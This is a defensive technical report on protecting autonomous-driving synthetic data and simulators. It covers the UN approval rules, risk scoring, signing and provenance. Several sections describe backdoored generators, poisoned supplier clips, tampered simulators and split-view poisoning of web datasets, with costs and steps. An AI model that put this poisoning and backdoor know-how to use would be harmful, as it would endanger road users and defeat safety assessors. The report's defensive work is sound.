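The United Nations has two sets of rules for automated driving because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Its vehicle standards forum approved both in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a global technical regulation, which each participating country must take through its own legal process. A country that decides it cannot adopt the rules has to explain why, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the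 US road safety agency. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. It is not yet in force because the United Nations (2026), in a notice dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object. It takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do.

According to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe) and monitoring on the road than on tests with fixed pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible, and that authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more testing. A late change, recorded in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers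 to document what each simulator can be used for and its limits. This flexibility is reasonable because the technology varies so much between companies, but it leaves outsiders with fewer fixed numbers to check a safety case against.

Under UN Regulation No. 185, an assessor reviews the manufacturer's tests and then carries out "confirmatory" ones. The purpose of these confirmatory tests was still under discussion in April, while experts were drafting the guidance. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body SAE, would have them verify that the manufacturer's testing is "accurate" instead of "trustworthy", the word in the draft. In the worked example, all 9,920 reported results are accurate but the evidence as a whole is not trustworthy, so an assessor who only repeated reported scenarios would miss the fraud.

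SAE's second proposal, also titled *ADS* (2026), would partly close this gap by letting the authority identify situations missing from the evidence and request further tests under agreed protocols, though the manufacturer would know about those tests in advance. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposes that assessors choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and says they may run them in simulation. If they use the manufacturer's simulator, it will still contain any sensor settings that make the results look better. The guidance was due for further revision in September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

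The EU's general vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, requires member states to penalise false declarations and falsified test results, and allows the Commission to fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. In June 2025 the British government said it expected to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

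The British offences could clearly cover a safety case built on filtered scenarios, because leaving out the failures makes the remaining results misleading. But a criminal penalty only deters people who think they might be caught, and neither law provides a way to find the 80 missing scenarios.

### Checks that could expose falsification

The table compares four controls. The entries are judgements, and they assume that someone independent of the developer carries out each check.

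| Falsification | Sealed scenarios | Track tests | Second simulator | Logs that cannot be rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scenarios deleted | Yes | Only if the assessor happens to pick a similar one | No, if it runs the shortened list | Yes, if the full list was logged first |
| Scenarios softened | Yes | Sometimes | No, if it reads the same files | Shows the edit |
| Favourable seeds | Yes, if the outside body picks the seeds | Rarely | Usually | Yes, if every run is logged |
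| Sensors too clean | No, if the tests run in the developer's simulator | Yes | Yes, if it has its own sensor models | Shows the change, not whether it was justified |
| Pass criteria loosened | Only if the outside body grades the tests | Yes, if the authority sets the criteria | No | Shows when and by whom |
| Results edited | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if the test program writes the log itself |

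Sealed scenarios guard against the widest range of cheating. The outside body has to draw its sample before the developer filters anything, or the sample will favour the car as much as the developer's suite does. It also has to run the tests itself or watch them being run. Once a developer has seen the scenarios, its engineers can tune the car to pass them, so the outside body needs a fresh set for each major release. Sealing the scenarios does not stop a system that recognises simulators from cheating.

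The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, told regulators that third-party or witnessed testing might lack the technical capacity to assess a car across the full range of complex situations. It also called the UN requirements on simulator credibility too prescriptive because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. The industry has an interest in lighter checks, but the point about capacity is fair. France's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that experts at a workshop on virtual testing in May listed auditors' skills among the matters they still had to agree on. But holding 5,000 scenario files and counting the failures takes much less expertise than judging whether a simulator's lidar model is realistic.

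Track tests are the best check on the sensors. An assessor can send a dummy cyclist towards the car at night and measure how far away the car first detects it. If the simulator gives 60 metres for the same scene and the track gives 40, something is wrong with the simulator, whether or not anyone intended it. However, track testing can cover only a small number of scenarios. If an assessor picked 30 at random from the original 10,000, there would be about a 21% chance of including any of the 80 deleted failures. Assessors should choose the hard cases deliberately, without telling the developer in advance which ones.

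A second simulator is expensive, and two simulators will often disagree even when nobody has tampered with either. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. If 40 scenarios come out differently and 36 of them pass only in the developer's simulator, the developer should have to explain why, although the other simulator may be stricter. The comparison is of little use if both simulators use the same sensor model or the same edited scenario files.

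A log that cannot be rewritten without detection costs the least of the four. Each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Because the developer could rebuild the whole chain, an outsider has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. The developer should log the full scenario list, the seeds and the pass criteria before the first test, then every result, including those from abandoned runs.

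A log of simulation runs cannot show that an entry was true when it was written, or that the log includes every run. An auditor can look for missing runs by comparing the log with the bills for computing time. If the developer paid for 14,000 runs but logged only 10,000, the developer should account for the other 4,000.

A regulator with little money could sensibly start by logging the test plan in advance and witnessing a few unannounced track tests. The log makes it hard to delete failures or choose favorable random seeds without leaving a trace. The track tests can expose simulated sensors that perform better than the real ones, which a log can't reveal.

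## Rating the threats and deciding what to defend first

A developer's security team has a limited budget and cannot protect every map, mesh, model and database at once. The car industry ranks threats using threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a method from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. TARA suits parts of a car, such as a braking computer. With some adjustment, it also works for a synthetic data pipeline, as long as the team treats the final numbers as rough estimates.

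### How the method works

*Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes seven steps. The team first lists the assets worth protecting and the damage that would follow if someone compromised them. For the night scenes, the damage might be a car that fails to brake for a delivery rider. Next, the team works out what could cause that damage, such as someone removing the riders' labels. It rates the impact, traces the attacker's path from entry to damage, and rates how feasible that path is. It then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decides what to do about the risk.

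The impact rating covers safety, money, operations and privacy. It depends only on an attack's consequences, so even a clever attack on something unimportant has a low impact, as Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*.

The standard doesn't prescribe a scale for feasibility, but an annex gives an example that adds up points for the effort an attack requires.

| Factor | Points |
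|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

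A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The standard's example matrix then gives the risk value.

| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If several paths lead to the same damage, the threat takes the rating of the easiest path. If an attack needs two separate steps, Unger and colleagues add the points for both steps. The backdoor in Gao and colleagues' reconstruction networks, for example, requires access to both the published weights and the victim's photographs. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) recommends scoring each attack method separately, because judging a whole tree of possible attacks at once is often unreliable.

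### Four threats, scored

Suppose a developer trains a generator on its own driving data, buys extra clips from a supplier, trains a driving policy in an open-source simulator, and keeps its test results in a database. The scores below use the standard's example scale, but they are illustrative judgements, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

| Threat | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
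|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider edits test results | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 | High | 5 |
| Supplier's clips carry poison | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Public generator has a backdoor | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low | 3 |
| Outsider modifies the simulator | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low | 2 |

All four threats have a severe impact here, because each could end with a car hitting a rider. A team could argue for rating the impact of the edited results as "major" instead, since the car is unchanged and road tests might still reveal the problem. That would lower its risk rating from 5 to 4.

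The insider needs a few minutes and no special skill. The 7 points are for confidential knowledge of how the results database works. The scale counts this knowledge as an obstacle even though the insider already has it.

The supplier's employee can follow a published method, such as Shuai and colleagues' method of altering clips, but needs to know the customer's file formats. The window of opportunity is moderate because the customer inspects a sample of each delivery. If the customer stopped inspecting, the window's score would drop to 1 point and the total to 11, which would raise the risk to 5.

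An attacker who publishes a poisoned generator needs rented processors and perhaps a month to prepare and test it. This developer trains its own generator, so the poisoned weights get in only if an engineer borrows them for a side project. The simulator attack is slow because the attacker, as a new contributor to an open-source project, has to earn the maintainers' trust and then hide the malicious logic from reviewers.

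### What one assumption can change

Suppose the developer saves money by fine-tuning weights from a public site. The generator's window of opportunity falls from 10 points to 1, its total falls to 12, and its risk rises from 3 to 5. The generator moves from third place to joint first, although the attacker is no more capable.

The estimate of time matters even more. Lu and colleagues needed about an hour to fine-tune a generator, but they tested it on everyday objects, not driving scenes. If adapting the attack to driving took six months instead of one, the total would rise from 12 to 25 and the risk would drop to 2, making the generator one of the two least urgent threats on the list.

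Some of that swing comes from the scale, which gives 4 points for one month and 17 for six. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) uses a scale that gives 10 points for six months. On that scale the generator would score 18, which means medium feasibility and a risk of 4.

Breier and Hou found the same instability in attacks on car electronics. They rated an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a computer's check on its own software. The attack scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first person to develop it, but 11 (high feasibility) for someone who repeats it from a published description and has a spare unit to practise on. They recommend using the second rating, because cars can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives others time to learn the method.

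That is also the safer assumption for poisoned generators, because researchers have already published the basic methods. The assumption makes less difference for the simulator, where an attacker spends most of the time earning trust. But an attacker who already maintains a popular add-on could skip that stage. Reducing the time from six months to one lowers the simulator's total from 27 to 14 and doubles its risk to 4.

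The standard's annex also describes two quicker ways to rate feasibility, but neither works well here. One is based only on how the attacker reaches the target, and it rates any attack over a network as high. All four threats can be carried out over a network, so all four would score 5.

The other borrows part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws. It multiplies weights for the attacker's route, the complexity of the attack, the privileges required and whether a user must take part:

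E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

If an insider edits results over the company network, and the attack has low complexity, requires high privileges and needs no help from anyone else, the formula gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85, or about 1.2 out of a maximum of 3.89. Scores up to 1.05 count as very low. The formula lowers the score because the attack requires high privileges, but the insider's employer has already granted them.

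The points system is the best of the three for a pipeline, but it has critics in the industry. According to Breier and Hou, one group found that it gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. An earlier study that Breier co-wrote on machine-learning models for automated driving concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort. A sensible team therefore records the reason for each score and calculates a second total from its most pessimistic plausible assumptions.

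### Where a method for car parts fits badly

The analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 applies to components that perform a function in the vehicle, and a synthetic data generator is never installed there. The standard also calls for companies to manage tools that can affect a component's security. These should include simulators and generators, but a team that starts from a list of vehicle parts could easily leave them out.

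The matrix's highest impact rating is "severe," whether an attack affects one car or every car a company sells. It therefore rates the impact of tampering with a single braking computer, which endangers the people near that vehicle, the same as that of poisoning a generator, which can affect the whole fleet because every car runs a model trained on the generator's output.

Breier and Hou deal with this by recording an attack's leverage separately. Leverage is "local" if the effect stays in one unit, and "extended" if the attacker gains something that many units share or defeats a safeguard that others depend on. For a severe, extended attack, they accept only test results, not a supplier's description of its safeguards, as proof that a defence works. Until the tests exist, the team rates the attack as if the safeguards were absent.

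They designed this for physical attacks on finished electronics and excluded supply-chain tampering, but the principle still makes sense for a generator. A team should not lower the score on the assumption that fine-tuning on data from its own drives will probably remove a backdoor, especially since fine-tuning did not fully remove backdoors in Ding and colleagues' tests.

The method has no factor for the delay between tampering and harm, because "elapsed time" covers only the attacker's work. In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues divide the life of a backdoor into five phases: someone plants it, it lies dormant through training and testing, something on the road activates it, it distorts a prediction or action, and the system stores the outcome as legitimate experience. In the last phase, a log of a car driving straight towards a rider could become source material for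 the next generator.

A rating therefore has to remain usable after the project that produced the data ends. The team needs to know which generator contributed to which model for as long as cars with that model are on the road. If researchers find a backdoor in a public generator in 2029, a developer that used it in 2026 will have to trace its effects, perhaps after the engineers who did the work have left.

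Ratings also go out of date because better tools reduce the effort an attack takes. A new code release can turn six months of research into a week of work, and AI coding tools shorten many of the remaining steps, so an annual review may be too slow. Breier and Hou reopen a decision when the system's design changes, when a new kind of attacker becomes relevant, or when someone publishes an attack on a similar component. A pipeline team could review its ratings after the same events, and should also do so after any change of supplier or pretrained weights.

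### Choosing what to defend

ISO/SAE 21434 allows four responses to a risk. A company can avoid it by removing its source, reduce it with protective measures, share it through contracts or insurance, or accept it. Sharing is a weak response to a safety risk because a contract can make a supplier pay for poisoned clips but can't protect a rider the car fails to see.

Breier and Hou's idea of dominance helps a team decide what to defend first. One attack dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. Someone with write access to the training data could spend an afternoon deleting the labels of riders in dark clothing, or several weeks designing a clean-label pattern that makes the car miss riders. Until the team can detect deleted labels, an expensive search for hidden patterns protects it very little. Once it can, the hidden pattern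 may become the easiest remaining attack, and the team has to rate it again.

Dominance applies only if both attacks do the same damage. A backdoor lets an attacker choose when the car fails, which deleting labels does not, so a team worried about targeted attacks should keep both on its list.

If the developer in the example starts using outside weights, the insider and the public generator both score 5. Protecting the test results should come first, because a tamper-evident log is cheap and doesn't require research into hidden behavior in neural networks. Next, the team has to decide whether the outside weights save enough money to justify the cost of testing them. If they don't, going back to its own generator avoids most of the risk. The supplier's clips come third, unless they go straight into training without inspection, in which case they should come first.

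The simulator's low score is the least reliable because it covers only one route of attack. An outsider could also steal an engineer's password, perhaps through one of the malicious Python packages that Haque and colleagues describe, and change the company's own copy of the simulator. That might take a week (1 point), an expert (6), confidential knowledge of the company's setup (7), a moderate window (4) and standard equipment (0). The total is 18, which gives a risk of 4. The easiest route determines the rating, so the team should restrict access to its own copy before it addresses the threat from patient contributors.

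### What the rules ask of development data

In many countries, UN Regulation No. 155 already requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system and carry out a vehicle-level risk assessment to get type approval, which is an authority's approval of a vehicle before sale. The management system must cover the development phase and risks from suppliers, so an authority could reasonably ask how a manufacturer protects its training data.

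The regulation doesn't address that question directly. It lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, including the theft of cryptographic keys and debugging ports left open after development. The list doesn't include poisoned training data, and its closest entry to pipeline tampering covers staff who abuse their access to the servers that support vehicles on the road.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is more relevant because it covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and treats a dataset as something that engineers must specify, design, verify and maintain. A team that followed it would be more likely to notice missing night scenes or wrong labels. But it focuses on errors rather than attacks, and it gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, which appear to include synthetic data generators. It is also voluntary unless a customer or authority requires it.

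The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, covers deliberate poisoning. It classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. Its categories for training data, model and source code match the poisoned clips, the public generator and the modified simulator, respectively. It has no good category for an insider who edits results, because "control of test data" means altering a trained model's inputs. The taxonomy provides a shared vocabulary and describes possible defences, but does not require anyone to use them.

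The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to guard against poisoning. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises the provision, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The full text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires measures "where appropriate" against attempts to manipulate training data or "pre-trained components used in training", which could well include a downloaded generator.

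This duty does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into Sections A and B, which determine how the Act's rules apply. Copies of the annex at Mishcon de Reya and Hugging Face list the two main vehicle approval laws in Section B, as items 18 and 19. For high-risk systems in Section B products, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies only a few articles of the Act, and Article 15 is not among them. Makers of Section A products, such as lifts and toys, must comply with Article 15 from 2 August 2028 if their AI systems count as high-risk.

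The provision can still affect cars indirectly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), as amended by the AI Act, requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes technical rules for AI safety components in automated vehicles. Those requirements include Article 15, and a driving model whose failure endangers people counts as a safety component. But the obligation falls on the Commission, not on carmakers, and "into account" lets the Commission require less than Article 15 does.

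## Securing the inputs and recording where they came from

Government advice on protecting training data is voluntary. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with two other American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends hashes, digital signatures and a permanent log of changes. It covers AI systems in general, so a team that makes synthetic driving data has to extend the advice to meshes, scenario files and simulator code.

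### Listing the inputs and fixing their versions

The team first lists every input from outside its control, starting with the points of entry in its threat model. For code, it can generate a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the packages a program contains. Haque and colleagues used such tools to look for vulnerable third-party packages in open-source driving software. The team has to add the rider mesh, the map and the pretrained weights by hand. Each entry needs a supplier and a named person responsible for it. The team should remove any input if nobody can explain why it is there.

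Next, the team fixes each input to an exact version by recording its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. A name such as "rider_v2" or "latest" is not enough, because whoever controls the name can put a different file behind it. The most common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character hash however large the file is. Changing one pixel of the rider's jacket produces a completely different hash, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a paper on an image dataset, explains that some storage systems use the hash as the file's address, so a changed file cannot keep its old address.

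The team stores the hash when it approves a file. The pipeline then recomputes the hash before each use and stops if the two differ. Python's package installer, pip, has a mode that does this, and NVIDIA recommends it as a defence against tampering and against packages whose names imitate well-known ones. For a dataset of a million files, the team can hash every file and then hash the list of hashes to get a single value to check.

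This doesn't work for a model that runs on a supplier's server, such as a hosted vision-language model that labels frames. A local copy solves the problem. Otherwise, the team can save every label with the date and the model version the supplier reports, and send the same hundred frames each week to check whether the labels change.

### Checking who supplied a file

An attacker who can replace a mesh on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires the supplier's secret key. The supplier makes the signature from that key and the file's hash, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it.

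In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the tool works with models of any format and size. Google (2025), which developed it with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, says it lets users verify that the model they run is exactly the one its developers made.

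Suppliers who don't want to manage a secret key can use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an online account. The checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to specify the signer's expected identity, because an attacker can open an account and put a valid signature on a poisoned generator. The team should get the supplier's identity from the contract, not the download page.

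NVIDIA's instructions use DashCamNet, which detects objects in dashcam images, as an example. The user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the checking tool. All three files come from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so someone who took over that service could replace them together. A careful team would save the first certificate it downloads and compare later copies with it.

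*From Model to Trust* (2025), listed as a SciPy talk, extended the method to datasets and related files, so a company that sells rider scenes could sign them the same way. Public counts of signed models and datasets are hard to find. OpenSSF presents Kaggle, Google's data science site, as an example for other hosts to follow, which suggests signing is not yet routine.

If a supplier doesn't sign its files, the team can sign them itself when they arrive, as the NSA guidance recommends for every dataset. The team can then detect any change made after it inspected the files, but the signature gives no information about what happened to them earlier. The guidance also recommends signature methods that should resist quantum computers, which is sensible because a car developed with the data may still be on the road in 2040.

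### Loading weights and running the simulator

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores only numbers, with their names and dimensions. The team should accept model weights in that format and convert any others on an isolated machine. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has a restricted mode for opening older files, but in 2025 its developers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file run code anyway. Some models also come with their own Python code, which someone has to review separately. Weights stored in a safe format can still contain a backdoor.

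The team should build the simulator in a fresh environment with no internet access, using only packages whose hashes it has approved. The build system then issues a signed record of the source code, the other inputs and the system that produced the program. Google (2023) proposed using these records for machine-learning models too, under a standard called SLSA. SLSA's third build level requires the build system to stop one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses. The attacker used such a cache to get into the first compromised Ultralytics packages. The team can also build the same code on two separate machines, remove harmless differences such as embedded dates, and compare the hashes.

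The simulator should be able to read only the approved inputs and write only to one output folder, with no access to the internet, passwords or other datasets. An attacker who takes over the simulator through a malicious mesh can then spoil that batch of scenes but can't reach the company's other systems. A virtual machine is safer than a container for files from unknown sources, because containers share the host's kernel.

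The NSA guidance also recommends secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. Some can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program they loaded. This would let a developer check that a supplier made its scenes with the agreed version of a simulator. It would not help if that version already contained malicious code.

### Requiring a second person

No one acting alone should be able to change an approved mesh, scenario file, simulator setting or label set. One person signs the proposed change, a second person signs to approve it, and the storage system rejects any change without both signatures. The rule also has to cover automated accounts. An AI agent should not be able to approve its own change or get approval from another agent that works for the same engineer.

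Changes to text files are easy to review. For example, lowering a rider's speed in a scenario file shows up as one changed line. To review changes to a 3D mesh, the reviewer needs software that shows the old and new versions from many angles and lists the textures and dimensions that changed.

If a team makes 40 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing every change takes almost seven hours a day. The team could instead let engineers experiment freely in a separate area and require approval only when a file moves into the training data or the test suite.

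### The record for one clip

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from and what was done to it. It can be more complete for synthetic data than for a photograph, because software controls every step. The simulator can write the record at the same time as the clip. The table shows a made-up example for one night scene, with shortened hashes.

| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Output | Clip 0412, hash 9c41…; labels, hash e07a… |
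| Source log | Test drive of 3 March, hash 51bd… |
| Map | Version 18, hash c2f6… |
| 3D models | Delivery rider, hash 7be2…; 14 others |
| Scenario file | Oncoming rider at 6 m/s, hash a93c… |
| Simulator | Code version 4d1e…, build record 88f0… |
| Generator | Day-to-night model, weights hash 30ca… |
| Settings | Camera noise, rain and exposure, hash 6d25… |
| Random seed | 771204 |
| People | Engineer who requested the clip, colleague who approved the inputs |
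| Signature | Made with the pipeline's key |

Suppose the asset library warns its customers that the rider model contains a planted patch. The team searches its records for 7be2… and finds 640 clips across three training datasets and one test suite.

The team then has to look for anything made from those clips. One of the three datasets was used to train a new generator, which has since produced 12,000 clips for a fourth dataset. The records of those clips don't list the rider model, so a search for the mesh's file name would miss the fourth dataset. The records do list the generator's weights, and the generator's record lists the dataset it was trained on. The team follows these links forward until it finds nothing new, and ends up with four datasets, every driving model trained on any of them, one test suite and the generator.

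The result is a list of clips to examine, some of which may be harmless, for instance if the rider is behind a bus throughout. The team can also use the same record to rerun a scene.

The search fails if someone resizes the rider model and saves it without a record, because the new file has a different hash. The NSA guidance recommends documenting every lasting modification in a new entry and keeping the records in a signed, append-only database. The team should check the database's certificate at the start of each training run, and stop and investigate if the check fails. At two kilobytes per clip, the records for a million clips would take up only two gigabytes.

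The software for this is still developing. The Coalition for Secure AI describes its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) as a step towards tamper-proof records for machine learning. A driving team will probably have to write its own code to connect its simulator to a system that keeps such records.

### Datasets made of web links

The publishers of many large image datasets release only a list of web links with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can use that delay in what they call split-view poisoning. When a website owner lets a domain name expire, the attacker can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new picture with the original caption.

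An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each, by spending $60 on expired domains that had hosted some of the images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released. Collecting its links had taken nearly a year, and by then 0.1% of the images were on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

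The researchers bought some of the domains to find out whether people still downloaded these datasets. They logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label they intended 60% of the time.

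Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks in two datasets and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. That search is several years old, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, still says that securing web-scale datasets needs to become a priority.

The best defence is for the publisher to include a hash of every image, so that the user's software can discard any that have changed. Six of the datasets in the study now do this. The check also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had probably resized or recompressed many of the rest. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of the images, but an attacker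 can design a poisoned image to match it.

### Driving videos on YouTube

Publishers also distribute driving video as links. OpenDriveLab's *OpenDV-YouTube* provides descriptions and driving commands for YouTube videos that users have to download themselves. The world model that Shuai and colleagues attacked in their rider experiment was first trained on this collection of more than 1,700 hours of video, according to *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025). *GenAD* (2024), which introduced the collection, suggests that companies fine-tune its model on their in-house data. A commercial system could therefore depend on these videos even if its developer never downloaded them.

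The expired-domain attack does not work on YouTube, because nobody can buy YouTube's domain and each new upload gets a new address. But a channel's owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's password, can trim a video or blur part of the picture. The OpenDV annotations identify each clip by its first and last frames, so if someone cut ten seconds from the start of a video, a command such as "turn left" could be attached to the wrong moment. Vimeo is more exposed because it lets paying users replace a video and keep the same link.

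An attacker could also upload poisoned driving footage that would appeal to dataset publishers and wait for one to find it. A hash would not help then, because it would be computed from footage that was already poisoned.

The newest driving collection has the same weakness. In *CROWD*, Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) assembled 36,204 hours of city driving from 82,484 YouTube uploads. They release the video identifiers, the start and end times, and the objects an automatic detector found in each frame. They publish a hash of the detector's weights, but the dataset's listed fields include no hash of the videos.

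Hashes of the videos would be awkward to use because YouTube compresses each upload in several ways, so two honest users can get different files of the same drive. The files that Alam and colleagues downloaded came in three compression formats. As a rough alternative, a team could run the same detector on its own download and compare the results with the published detections. This should expose a blurred-out rider or a ten-second shift, but probably not a faint pattern.

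Videos also disappear. YouTube returned no information for 2,762 of the uploads in CROWD, probably because many of them are no longer public. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) attempted 130 million downloads for *LAION-BVD*, which covers video of all kinds, and only about 60% succeeded. They added no safety filter when they collected the videos, because the platforms already moderate them. But moderators look for violent or illegal content, and would have no reason to remove a video of a rider in an unusual helmet.

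No one appears to have tested split-view poisoning on driving video, so its effect there is unknown. The safest approach is to download once, inspect and hash the files, and train only from that stored copy. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this for an image dataset, which its maintainers can store because the images are in the public domain. Most YouTube videos are under copyright, so a developer would need to check whether it may keep copies.

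### What a valid record cannot show

A signature proves only who signed a file. If an artist hides a patch on the rider's jacket and then signs the mesh, the signature is valid and every later hash matches. The same is true if a publisher trains a backdoor into a generator and then signs it.

The NSA guidance suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier that has never checked for compromised data could honestly sign this. It is better to ask for the list of sources, filtering methods and test results, all of which the guidance also mentions.

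A harmful change by an authorised insider also leaves a valid record. Suppose an engineer deletes the labels of riders in dark clothing and a hurried colleague approves the change. The record will be complete and correctly signed, so it won't raise an alarm. Once someone notices the problem, investigators can use the record to see who made the change, when, and in which files. This may also deter an engineer who knows about it.

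The record's accuracy also depends on the program that writes it, because a tampered simulator could load one mesh and list another. The signing key should be on a separate system that the simulator's developers cannot control, but this protects the record only after the simulator has written it.

### Making data in-house or buying it

Making everything in-house removes some suppliers, but it is expensive. Suppose a developer needs 200 models of riders and pedestrians. If an artist spends four days on each and costs $600 a day, the total is $480,000. Buying them for $150 each, spending $225 to check each and paying $20,000 to assess the supplier would cost $95,000. These prices are illustrative, but the gap is large enough that most developers will buy at least some of their models.

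A sensible compromise is to make only the few models that appear in the most safety tests. Making ten would cost $24,000 at the same rates. Labels are easier to check, so they are good candidates for buying.

Because weights are hard to vet, a developer may prefer to train its own generator. The preliminary experiments before the training of VaViM's largest model took 10,186 processor hours, or about $31,000 at $3 an hour, which a car company could easily afford. But the model was trained largely on YouTube videos, so a developer that trains its own generator may still rely on outside data.

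Checking video by hand is slow. Alam and colleagues used software to flag 52,838 places where a CROWD video might contain a cut, and a person had reviewed only 7,347 by the time of release. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the rest would take about 380 hours and would check only for cuts, which are much easier to see than poisoned data. The NSA guidance advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use data crawled from the web for now. A developer with its own test cars could follow that advice for its training data but would lose much of the variety that makes web video useful.

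## Checking each generated scene against what was requested

A valid signature and a complete record don't prove that a clip shows what it should. Someone has to check a recorded drive by eye, because there is no list of who was on the street. But a simulated scene is generated from a request, so software can compare the scene with that request. For example, if the scenario file puts an oncoming rider 40 metres ahead at 6 metres per second, a short program can calculate where the rider should be in every frame.

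A team can run the comparisons that need the fewest resources on every file. The more demanding ones make more sense for test suites and for clips that have already failed a less demanding check.

### Comparing the file with the request

The first check compares the scenario file with the simulator's log and takes a fraction of a second. It covers the number and type of road users, their starting positions and speeds, the weather, and the length of the clip. The check should use the approved copy of the scenario file, because if someone had edited the working copy, the log would match the edited version and the check would miss the change.

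Simulators don't always log enough to check a scene against the request. CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed in the scene, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). Placement can fail without any tampering, for example because a parked car is in the same spot. A team that uses CARLA should therefore query the simulator for its list of road users once the scene has started, and save the result with the clip.

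This check catches a simulator that leaves riders out or slows them down, as long as its log is accurate. A tampered simulator could log a rider and never draw one. The check also misses changes to the request. If someone lowered the rider's speed in the approved file, the slower rider would still match it. A patch on the rider's jacket wouldn't appear in the comparison.

### Running the scene again

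The team can also rerun the simulator with the recorded inputs, settings and random seed and compare the two outputs. Comparing hashes is enough only if the simulator produces identical output each time, and several studies have found that the most popular simulator does not.

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues ran six short scenes at a T-junction in CARLA, 1,000 times each. They logged every road user's position ten times a second and calculated how much the positions varied between runs. They also loaded the computer with other work to test whether the extra load changed the variation.

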